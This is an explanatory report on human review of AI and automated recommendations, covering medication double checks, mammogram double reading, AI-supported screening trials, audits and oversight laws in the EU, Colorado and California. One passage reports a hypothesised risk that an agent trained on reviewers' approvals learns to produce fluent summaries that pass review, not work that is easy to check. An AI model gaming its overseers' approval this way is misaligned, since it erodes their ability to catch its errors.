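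Double checks did not significantly reduce errors when the hospital required them. The odds of an error were 11% lower, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. When nurses chose to double-check a dose that did not require it, the odds were 29% lower, and that difference was statistically significant. Nurses may think harder about a check they chose to make, but those who chose to check may also have been more careful already. Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

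These results provide little evidence about independent checks, because the nurses made so few of them. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, found that double checks by nurses in a simulated care scenario caught more errors than single checks but still missed many. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and judged only three to be of good quality. One of the three linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

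Experts disagree about what hospitals should do given such weak evidence. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers* replied to Koyama and colleagues that hospitals should keep using independent double checks, but judiciously. *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, an article on an Australian hospital news site, argues against making them mandatory. It cites an evaluation of 4,417 children over 40 months, which found that errors, deaths and length of stay did not increase when mandatory double checks of high-risk medicines ended. That is reassuring about ending these routine checks, which were probably mostly primed, but a study of that size could miss a small rise in deaths.

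### Two radiologists and one mammogram

The case for a second reader is stronger in breast screening. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) studied 99,013 Dutch mammograms in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the other's answer. The first reader found 616 cancers, and the second found another 82.

The two readers missed many of the same cancers. An extra check of certain scans found six more cancers, and doctors diagnosed another 162 before the women's next screening, bringing the total to 866. The first reader caught 71% of these and missed 250. The second reader caught a third of those 250. If the two readers were equally skilled, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.54 between their misses.

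Some of that overlap was unavoidable, because cancers that appear between screenings may have been invisible or absent when the radiologists looked. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* cites research that found highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram in only 20% to 30% of such cases. If nobody could have found the others, the correlation for visible cancers falls to between 0.2 and 0.3, and the second reader caught more than half of the visible cancers that the first missed. Two careful readers of the same image can therefore catch many of each other's misses, but only where the image shows signs of cancer.

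The second reader also added 530 recalls of women who did not have cancer, between six and seven for each extra cancer found, because the programme recalled a woman for more tests if either radiologist was suspicious. A Danish programme instead used arbitration to settle disagreements. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* reports that the first reader there found 63.7% of cancers and the full process found 73.9%. The share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared was almost the same, at 97.8% for the first reader and 97.9% for the full process. The two programmes differ in other ways, but the Danish figures show that adding a second reader does not always increase false alarms.

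Results also depend on whether the second reviewer can see the first one's answer. *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* (2014) describes a Dutch programme that switched every month between hiding the first radiologist's decision from the second and showing it. Across 87,487 mammograms, the programme found 83% of cancers when the decision was hidden and 76% when it was shown. The false alarm rate was also higher when the decision was hidden, at 2.6% compared with 2.2%.

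A second reader gives little protection against an influence that acts on both readers, such as the same AI output, even if neither sees the other's answer. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists double-read 758 examinations, 379 of which showed cancer, and discussed the difficult ones. They found 307 of the cancers without AI support and 284 with it. With the AI, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed. They also raised fewer false alarms, 53 instead of 124, so the AI seems to have made both readers require stronger signs of cancer. The researchers had calibrated the AI for ordinary screening, where cancer is far less common than in this test, so the loss may be smaller in a clinic.

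### The Swedish screening trial

A large Swedish trial tested whether AI could identify which scans need a second reader. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results for about 106,000 women, who were randomly assigned to standard or AI-supported screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the other group, the AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, about a tenth of the total, and one radiologist read the rest.

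| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in cancers found at screening was statistically significant. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some grow too slowly to cause harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they did, but the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

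An earlier analysis by Lång and colleagues, covering the first 80,000 women, found that radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group than in the other group (46,345 versus 83,231).

One AI-supported radiologist was enough for most scans partly because the task was narrow. She could look at the whole set of images herself and only had to decide whether to call the woman back. A doctor approving a discharge can't read all 400 entries and has to consider much more than one disease to decide whether the patient is safe to go home.

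In earlier studies of the same AI version, 87% to 90% of the cancers detected by screening were in scans with a score of 10. Under standard double reading, about nine-tenths of second readings therefore go to the other scans, which contain only 10% to 13% of those cancers. The researchers used the score to direct second readings to the scans most likely to show cancer.

As another safeguard, only radiologists with more than two years' experience in breast imaging could read scans alone. For scans with scores of 8 to 10, the AI marked suspicious areas, but the radiologist read the scan without the marks before turning them on. The AI also flagged the riskiest 1% of scans, and the radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the alarm was obviously false.

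Finally, the researchers decided in advance that AI-supported screening would count as safe only if it was finding more than three cancers per 1,000 women after 80,000 women had enrolled. It was finding 6.1. They then followed the women for cancers that screening had missed. A hospital that adopts the AI score without this follow-up lacks one of the trial's safeguards.

In the trial's standard group, the second radiologist could see the first one's decision. The Dutch programme found this less effective than hiding the decision. The trial therefore does not show that one AI-supported radiologist does better than two who decide independently. It also does not separate the benefit of the risk scores from that of the marks. All the readings took place at one centre, with 16 radiologists and one type of scanner.

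AI can also work as a separate reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. The AI could send a scan for discussion even if neither radiologist had found anything suspicious. This arrangement did better than ordinary double reading. In November 2026, England began a trial of AI-aided screening that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

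### Planting errors and auditing decisions

A hospital can measure its doctors' catch rates by planting known errors among the real recommendations and counting how many each doctor rejects. Suppose a doctor reviews 2,640 discharges a year and the hospital adds 50 invented patients whom the software wrongly recommends sending home. If she rejects 20 of those recommendations, her estimated catch rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28% to 54%. The hospital can't get this figure from her ordinary work because it doesn't know which of the real recommendations were wrong.

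The 50 planted errors would also raise the share of wrong recommendations she sees from 1% to nearly 3%, which might keep her more alert. But she may learn to recognise the invented patients, and the hospital can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of. If the planted errors are more obvious than the AI's real mistakes, the measured catch rate will be too high.

Planted errors can measure how well reviewers catch mistakes. Researchers have used simulated weapons to test airport screeners, and Anthropic's dangerous command was also a planted error. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors in the output of AI agents and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. Their paper does not test whether this would help reviewers catch more real errors.

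Audits can find faults that nobody thought to plant. An independent doctor could pick one approved discharge at random each working day and read all 400 entries, which would take about 67 minutes. She would then see both entries in every dangerous pair. She could also compare the record with a new blood test, which could expose the misfiled potassium result. Because wrong discharges are rare, her 220 audits a year may find only one or two, but even one may reveal a fault in the laboratory's filing system that affects many patients.

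Audits can find more if they concentrate on suspicious cases. In the programme that Coolen and colleagues studied, the mammographer who took the pictures also noted whether she would recall the woman. If she would have but both radiologists cleared the scan, a supervising radiologist looked again. These extra reviews led to 22 recalls and found six cancers, so 27% of the recalls were right, compared with 13% of the recalls added by the second reader.

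### Watching for patterns across many cases

Some faults that can't be seen in a single case are obvious across many. Suppose a software update starts recording one ward's weights in pounds but labels them as kilograms. A doctor who sees a weight of 170 kg may assume the patient is very heavy. But the ward's average weight would jump from 78 to 172 overnight, and anyone looking at a chart of the averages would know something was wrong.

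Outcomes can also reveal patterns. If a ward discharges 200 patients a month and 20 of them usually come back within thirty days, 30 or more returns in one month would happen by chance less than once in fifty months. No single doctor is likely to notice ten extra returns spread across several doctors' patients. But a hospital that watched fifty wards this way would get nearly one false alarm a month, and it would learn of a real fault only after the patients had come back. It might never detect a fault that harms one patient in a thousand.

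The same method can monitor reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether a person spends less time on each review while approving the same share, disagrees with the AI less often as the day goes on, or stops asking for more information when the stakes rise. They present the last measure as a new proposal.

Such figures are easy to misread. The English breast-screening specialists sped up during a session without finding significantly fewer cancers. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this kind of tracking is workplace surveillance, and that a measure becomes less reliable once people know they are being judged by it. For example, a doctor who knows that the hospital times her reviews can leave a record open without reading it.

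### Sending people only some of the cases

Review time is limited, so a hospital could send doctors only the cases where the AI is uncertain or a mistake would do serious harm. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 recommendations are wrong. If doctors glance at all of them and catch 30% of the errors, they stop 30. If the software instead refers 1,000 cases that contain 60 of the errors, doctors could spend ten times as long on each case. If they then caught 60% of those errors, they would stop 36. They would also see a wrong recommendation in 6% of cases rather than 1%, which should help them stay alert, and they would have far fewer correct recommendations to wrongly overrule.

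The other 9,000 recommendations would take effect without review, including 40 wrong ones. The method works only if the software correctly identifies the doubtful cases. At the same 60% catch rate, the referred cases would have to contain at least half of the errors to match the quick glance at everything. If the software assigns high confidence to a wrong recommendation because of a false entry in the record, no doctor reviews the case.

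The Swedish trial is good evidence for referral by risk, but it tested a cautious version in which at least one radiologist read every scan. Yan's experiment compared referring only some of an AI agent's actions to people with referring every action, and the difference was too small to show which was better.

Hospitals already do something similar when they double-check only the most dangerous medicines. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of Italian units for newborn babies, found that double checks during drug preparation detected errors more effectively when they covered only high-risk drugs than when they covered all drugs. But the survey compared units that may differ in many other ways, including how well they record errors.

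### Smaller claims and automated checks

A doctor can check "this patient can safely go home" more easily if the software splits it into separate claims. It might list that the fever ended two days ago, that kidney function is stable, that every drug dose suits the patient and that the patient's daughter will be at home, with a link to the evidence for each. A pharmacist can then check the doses while a nurse phones the daughter, so nobody has to keep all the facts in mind at once. Because the two reviewers use different evidence, they are also less likely to miss the same errors.

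Even if each of ten claims has a 98% chance of being true, independently of the others, there is an 18% chance that at least one is false. The recommendation can also be wrong when all ten are true, because the list leaves out a claim that matters or because two facts that are harmless separately are dangerous together. The maze experiments support the general principle of making answers easier to check, since people relied less on wrong answers when checking was much easier than solving the problem, but they do not show that anyone can split a discharge decision into a complete list of claims.

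Software can check some of these claims without the lapses that boredom causes in human reviewers. But it also misses errors, and some may be the same ones the reviewer misses. For example, Anthropic's testers caught a smaller share of the dangerous commands that an automated check had missed than of all dangerous commands.

An automated check also makes the remaining errors rarer. If it removes 89% of the wrong discharge recommendations, the share of recommendations reaching the doctor that are wrong falls from 1% to about 0.1%. At a dozen discharges a day, she will see a wrong one about once every 76 working days instead of once every eight. Her patients are much safer, but she is likely to catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. A hospital should therefore measure the check and the doctor together, because their separate catch rates would overstate how many errors they catch as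 a pair.

### Tools that support the reviewer's thinking

Mitchell and colleagues argue that most of today's tools are wrongly designed around the AI agent instead of the reviewer. The agent shows its plans, tool calls and reasoning in whatever form its process produces them, and the reviewer has to make sense of them while doing her own work. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to take what the reviewer needs in order to think as seriously as the agent's abilities.

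Some proposals change when or how a person approves an agent's work. Instead of asking about each step, an agent could finish a meaningful unit of work and show all its changes together, so that the reviewer can judge how they fit. Before a serious action, the software could ask the reviewer what evidence would change their mind. An organisation could also add a second reviewer for the most consequential actions, but the two will tend to miss the same errors unless they work independently.

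Other designs change the reviewer's job. She should regularly do the work without AI, so she can still recognise a bad answer, and she should not benefit when the output is approved. Her employer should not reward her for how many approvals she completes. A hospital that judges doctors by how quickly they free beds gives them a reason, however the review screen is designed, to approve discharges.

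If developers train an agent on users' approvals, a tired reviewer who accepts any fluent summary could also teach it to write fluent summaries instead of making its work easier to check. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk, not something they have observed.

They argue that better explanations and logs would not be enough, because people rarely study every detail and explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust. Evidence supports some parts of their package, but the package as a whole remains a proposal. They also acknowledge early evidence that people may dislike tools that reduce overreliance, so an organisation that lets its staff choose may end up with the tool that takes the least effort to use.

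## What does the law require of the reviewer, and what happens in practice?

Some laws require a person to oversee certain automated systems, and others apply only when no person was properly involved in the decision. Both kinds of law have to distinguish actually reviewing a recommendation from just clicking to approve it.

### The EU's AI Act

Most of the duties in the European Union's 2024 AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring people or scoring borrowers. Article 14 requires the companies that build these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override or ignore that output, and stop the system.

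Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, particularly when it recommends what they should decide. Because this duty concerns awareness, a company might meet it with a good warning even if reviewers still accepted most wrong recommendations. Article 26 requires an organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors reviewers must catch or a minimum time for a review.

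The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a street camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the authority to decide have separately verified it. Requiring separate checks is sensible, because second readers of mammograms caught more when they could not see the first reader's decision. But two officers who compare the same blurred image with the same photograph can still make the same mistake. EU or national law can also waive the second check for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate. These authorities are among the most likely users of the software.

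The EU has postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

### The GDPR and a German credit score

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU law, already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

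Organisations have a reason to add a reviewer, because the word "solely" excludes decisions with real human involvement from Article 22. But Europe's data protection authorities warn in their *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling*, revised in 2018, that token involvement does not count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The doctor with 400 entries might therefore have to read the whole record, because she can't be sure which entries are relevant without opening them.

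In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her, it gave only a general explanation and argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

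The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell the applicant how it had calculated her score, and the bank could not have told her because it did not know.

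The judgment means that a loan officer's signature does not automatically take a score outside Article 22. But the court did not say how much a bank must rely on a score to be drawing on it "strongly". A careful bank might refuse nearly everyone with a low score because it has checked that the scores are good, but a careless bank might refuse just as many without checking.

### Colorado's presumption

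Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers automated systems that "materially influence" decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care, education and essential government services. Someone who gets an unfavourable decision can ask for "meaningful human review", to the extent commercially reasonable.

The text of Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) that the Senate amended on 6 May, eight days before the governor signed the act, defines such a review in detail. The reviewer must have authority to approve, change or override the decision. She must also:

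- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- have training in how to do the review;
- not default to the system's output;
- have enough information to understand the output's purpose, limits, types of input and main factors.

This review happens after a refusal and only on request. A sign-off comes earlier, and in Colorado it matters mainly because it affects whether the law covers the system. An employer might argue that a recruiter made the decision and the software's score had no influence. The state's attorney general adopted rules on this point on 19 November 2026. The rules presume that a score, ranking or recommendation about a person influenced the decision if the employer reviewed it before or while deciding, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruiting-industry newsletter that quotes the adopted text.

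The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided had independently analysed substantial information other than the output. It also helps to show that this person had the reasonably necessary time and the authority to do their own review, and expertise in the subject. In the rules' example, a hiring manager interviews every candidate, reads their work samples and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of that review. If the manager just hires the top name on a ranked list, the employer can't rebut it. The presumption concerns only whether the law covers the tool, so failing to rebut it doesn't mean the employer has discriminated against anyone.

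The wording changed considerably during drafting. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) sets out the August draft, whose factors included whether the decision matched the output and whether the decision-maker saw the primary evidence or only the output. An October draft applied the presumption when the decision-maker had reviewed the output and the decision was consistent with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that this confused correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who reached the same conclusion as the tool for her own reasons would trigger the presumption merely because both were right.

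That objection is sound, and the adopted presumption, as Staney quotes it, depends on whether the employer saw the output and no longer on whether it agreed. However, evidence that the employer made a decision inconsistent with the output can still help its case, so an employer might welcome having a few overrides on record, whether or not they were correct.

The experiments partly support the presumption. Most of the analysts who worked with Anthropic's AI agent repeated its arguments when explaining their choices, but few mentioned the agent. So a recruiter's sincere statement that the score made no difference is weak evidence. A written justification could satisfy a regulator and still be the software's reasoning in the recruiter's words. A choice the recruiter recorded before opening the score would be better evidence of independence.

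Colorado's law also leaves a gap for summaries. The Senate text excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise or organise information for certain human reviews. It also excludes uses in which the system only summarises information and produces no score, recommendation or other inference that influences the outcome. But a summary that omits an important entry can change a decision without recommending anything.

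The law's practical effect is uncertain for now. Staney reports that the adopted rules are not yet final, that only the attorney general can enforce the law, and that organisations get 60 days to fix a violation. A court has paused enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by Elon Musk's xAI.

### Four versions of the reviewer's job

California's new rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day and work more like the GDPR. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they apply only when a business makes a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. A Californian company with such a reviewer can avoid the rules, whereas a Colorado company has to show that the reviewer's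 work was independent of the output.

| The reviewer needs | EU AI Act | GDPR guidelines | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training or skill | Competence and training | Competence | Training; expertise helps rebut the presumption | Ability to interpret and use the output |
| Information about the case | Not specified | All the relevant data | Relevant, available primary evidence | Any other relevant information |
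| Time | Not specified | Not specified | Time reasonably necessary, as evidence against the presumption | Not specified |

All four require the reviewer to have authority, and only Colorado's mentions time. Yet a recommendation built from many inputs takes time to review, and the best-known record of a failed review is a measure of the time spent.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

In March 2023 Rucker, Miller and Armstrong published an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Cigna, a large American health insurer, used software to check whether the tests and procedures on a claim were ones it accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If they were not, the claim went to a company doctor to deny. Internal records showed that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way,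 spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former company doctor described rejecting claims in batches of 50, at about ten seconds a batch, without opening the patients' files.

Reviewing 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for perhaps a dozen or more doctors.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that the software speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures, that it matches codes and does not use AI, and that the reviews happen after treatment and so do not deny anybody care. A patient could still receive the bill. Cigna's description also affects how far the case applies to AI, because the software made only a simple comparison. A reviewer can confirm in a second or two that two codes do not match, but she can't find out in that time whether the patient's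 file gives a good reason for the test anyway, which is the part of the job that needs a doctor.

A short review can still be careful. The English breast-screening specialists often needed well under a minute, but they had the whole image in front of them and one question to answer. No doctor can open and read a file in 1.2 seconds, so an average that short is good evidence that nobody read most of the files.

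### Fewer than one change in a hundred

The second record concerns job centres in Poland, which from 2014 used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. The profile determined what help they could get, such as training or a subsidised job. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015), a report for the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon Foundation, describes the system. A clerk interviewed the person, entered the answers, and received a profile calculated from 24 items, including age, sex, disability and time out of work.

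The Polish government presented the profile as a tool to assist the clerk, who could change it. Clerks did so in 0.58% of cases. Researchers found that their reasons for leaving it unchanged included lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the software was objective. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the government should have set out the scope of the data in a statute instead of a ministerial regulation, and the government abandoned the system in 2019.

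The low override rate of 0.58% does not by itself prove that the clerks were rubber-stamping. Every error a reviewer catches leads to an override, so the errors she catches can't outnumber her overrides. If r is the override rate and p is the software's error rate, she catches at most r/p of the errors. With r at 0.58%, that limit depends on how often the software was wrong.

| Base error rate | Highest possible catch rate |
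|---|---|
| 0.58% | 100% |
| 1% | 58% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 20% | 3% |

The clerks' 0.58% override rate would reflect perfect review if only 0.58% of the profiles were wrong and the clerks changed exactly those. If a fifth were wrong, the clerks missed at least 97% of the errors. Nobody knows the true error rate, partly because there was no agreed answer to what an unemployed person's profile should have been. But sorting people into three groups from 24 items seems unlikely to have been right more than 99% of the time. The clerks' own explanations also suggest weak review, and are stronger evidence of it than the override rate.

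A count of overrides can also understate a reviewer's influence. A Polish clerk who disagreed with the likely profile could record an ambiguous answer more generously and get the result she wanted without an override. Similarly, when a doctor corrects an error in a patient's recorded weight and reruns the software, the system may count the new recommendation as one she simply accepted.

### Does a reviewer make a bad tool acceptable?

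Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, thinks laws like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared 41 policies that call for human oversight with the research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial tools. An agency can answer complaints about an algorithm's errors or bias by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and so avoid asking whether it should use the algorithm at all.

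Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one for that decision and give evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Based on the experiments, an agency could perhaps meet this demanding standard when the reviewer is a call screener who has spoken to the person reporting a concern, but could hardly meet it when the reviewer is an official who reads only the score.

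Part of Green's argument depends on what the agency would have done without a reviewer. If it would have used the tool anyway, a reviewer who catches even 20% of the tool's errors reduces the number of wrong decisions, as long as she doesn't overturn too many correct ones. If the agency felt able to buy the tool because a reviewer would check it, the harm from all the errors she misses counts against relying on a reviewer. Sele and Chugunova's experiment gives Green some support, since people were more willing to use an algorithm when they could adjust its answers, but their decisions were less accurate.

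The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish adds that reviewers can be victims of these arrangements too. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the person nearest an automated system to the part of a car that crushes in a collision to protect the passengers. The person takes the blame, which protects the system's reputation and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. A control panel light went out when the equipment signaled a valve to close, whether or not the valve had closed. The valve was stuck open, and the operators, who thought it was shut, made the accident worse. They received much of the blame.

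A later case is less clear-cut. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, while prosecutors did not charge Uber. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that her inattention was the probable cause of the crash, but also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. Vasquez neglected a real duty, but Uber had given her a job in which lapses of attention were predictable from experiments since Mackworth's.

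A doctor who signs off on a dozen discharges a day is in a similar position. If a patient dies after going home, the record will contain her signed approval and 400 entries that she could, in principle, have read.

### What a named person can add

Catching errors is only one reason to involve a person in a decision. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) also list giving reasons for the decision, treating the affected person with respect, taking responsibility, and slowing the process down. They argue that lawmakers should state which of these jobs they want the person to do, because each needs different conditions. For example, a reviewer needs special expertise to correct errors but not to slow the process down.

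A person may be better at handling appeals, for example, than at sign-off, because errors are more common among appealed decisions. Suppose a lender's software refuses 10,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. If half of those 100 appeal, and 2% of the others do, the reviewer gets 248 cases, of which 50 are wrong. About 20% of her cases are errors, compared with 1% of all refusals, so she has reason to stay alert, and with fewer cases she has far more time for each. Applicants can also give her information the software did not have, such as that a debt on their record belongs to somebody else.

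This works only if people appeal. ProPublica reported that Cigna, in its planning documents, assumed about 5% of patients would challenge one kind of denial. At that rate, 95 of the 100 wrong refusals would stand. If a hospital wrongly sends a patient home, she may not know there is anything to appeal until she gets worse.

People also need to know what to challenge. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that the graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed on Colorado's rules, argues that an affected person must be able to identify the grounds of a decision and investigate what may be wrong with them. Thornhill also wants organisations to record what human reviewers actually considered. Without that information, a notice can be accurate but nearly useless. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial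 Intelligence Service Rules* includes a sample notice telling a student that "a human reviewer verified the outcome of the decision", but a school could write the same thing if its reviewer had spent 1.2 seconds on it.

A reviewer who can refuse to continue may also be more useful than her catch rate suggests. Suppose a software update causes the same kind of error in 50 patients' recommendations, and the doctor has only a 10% chance of noticing it in each. If those chances are independent, she has a 99.5% chance of noticing it at least once (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). On average, she would miss it in nine patients first, but if she can then suspend the software, she protects later patients. This is a serious reply to Green, since an agency with no reviewer might not discover the error until people complained.

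The calculation assumes that she recognises the first case as a sign of a wider fault, reports it and has the power to stop the system. It also fails for errors that the record hides, because she has no chance of catching them however many patients she sees. A doctor who can only reject recommendations one at a time protects only one patient with each rejection, and a reviewer who expects trouble for raising an alarm may not raise it. Under those conditions she is closer to Elish's crumple zone than to a safeguard.

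### Which legal conditions have evidence behind them?

The evidence best supports giving reviewers information about the case. The child-welfare screeners, who had heard the caller, resisted incorrect scores caused by a glitch, and the few judges who outperformed an algorithm seem to have done so by using facts it lacked. Colorado's requirement to consider primary evidence fits these results. Its requirement that reviewers be able to understand the main factors behind an output has less support, since such explanations often failed to help people reject wrong answers. The AI Act similarly requires overseers to understand the system and interpret its output, but Article 14 does not require them to look at anything else about the person concerned.

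The evidence on training supports the AI Act's approach over Colorado's. In Skitka's flight simulation, teaching students about automation bias helped them catch wrong instructions, but telling them that they must check did not reliably help. Colorado's condition that a reviewer must "not default to the system output" is similar to telling students that they must check, unless the reviewer's training also explains how people come to defer. Even the training on automation bias did not reduce omission errors, in which people miss problems that the system fails to flag.

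The argument that reviewers need enough time rests more on arithmetic than on experiments. A reviewer who can open only 20 of 400 entries will usually miss a single fault in a place she did not expect. Programmers spent longer on a task when they fixed its hidden fault, but the fix itself may account for the extra time. None of the experiments gave people different amounts of time to review the same large record. Without that evidence, nobody can say whether the "time reasonably necessary" for a discharge is three minutes or an hour, and an employer will be tempted to define it as whatever its reviewers already spend.

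Every law requires the reviewer to have authority, but this is the condition the experiments test least. Nearly all of them let participants reject the AI's answer freely, so they can't show what happens to people who lack that power. They do suggest that formal authority is not enough. Participants flagged fewer figures if they had to type a correction for each one. The Polish clerks could change any profile, but some feared what their supervisors would think if they did. Allegheny County's screeners, however, resisted wrong high scores even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override one. None of these studies compared reviewers whose employer protected them from criticism with reviewers who lacked that protection.

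Colorado has added another condition, whose effect the experiments don't settle. Staney reports that when a rejected applicant asks for human review, the organisation must confirm the request within ten days and finish the review within 45, and that AI "may not assist". The ban should stop the reviewer from being swayed by a second AI opinion or relying on a summary with the same omission as the first. But if it also covers AI that searches a file for contradictions, she will lose that help and have to look for them herself.
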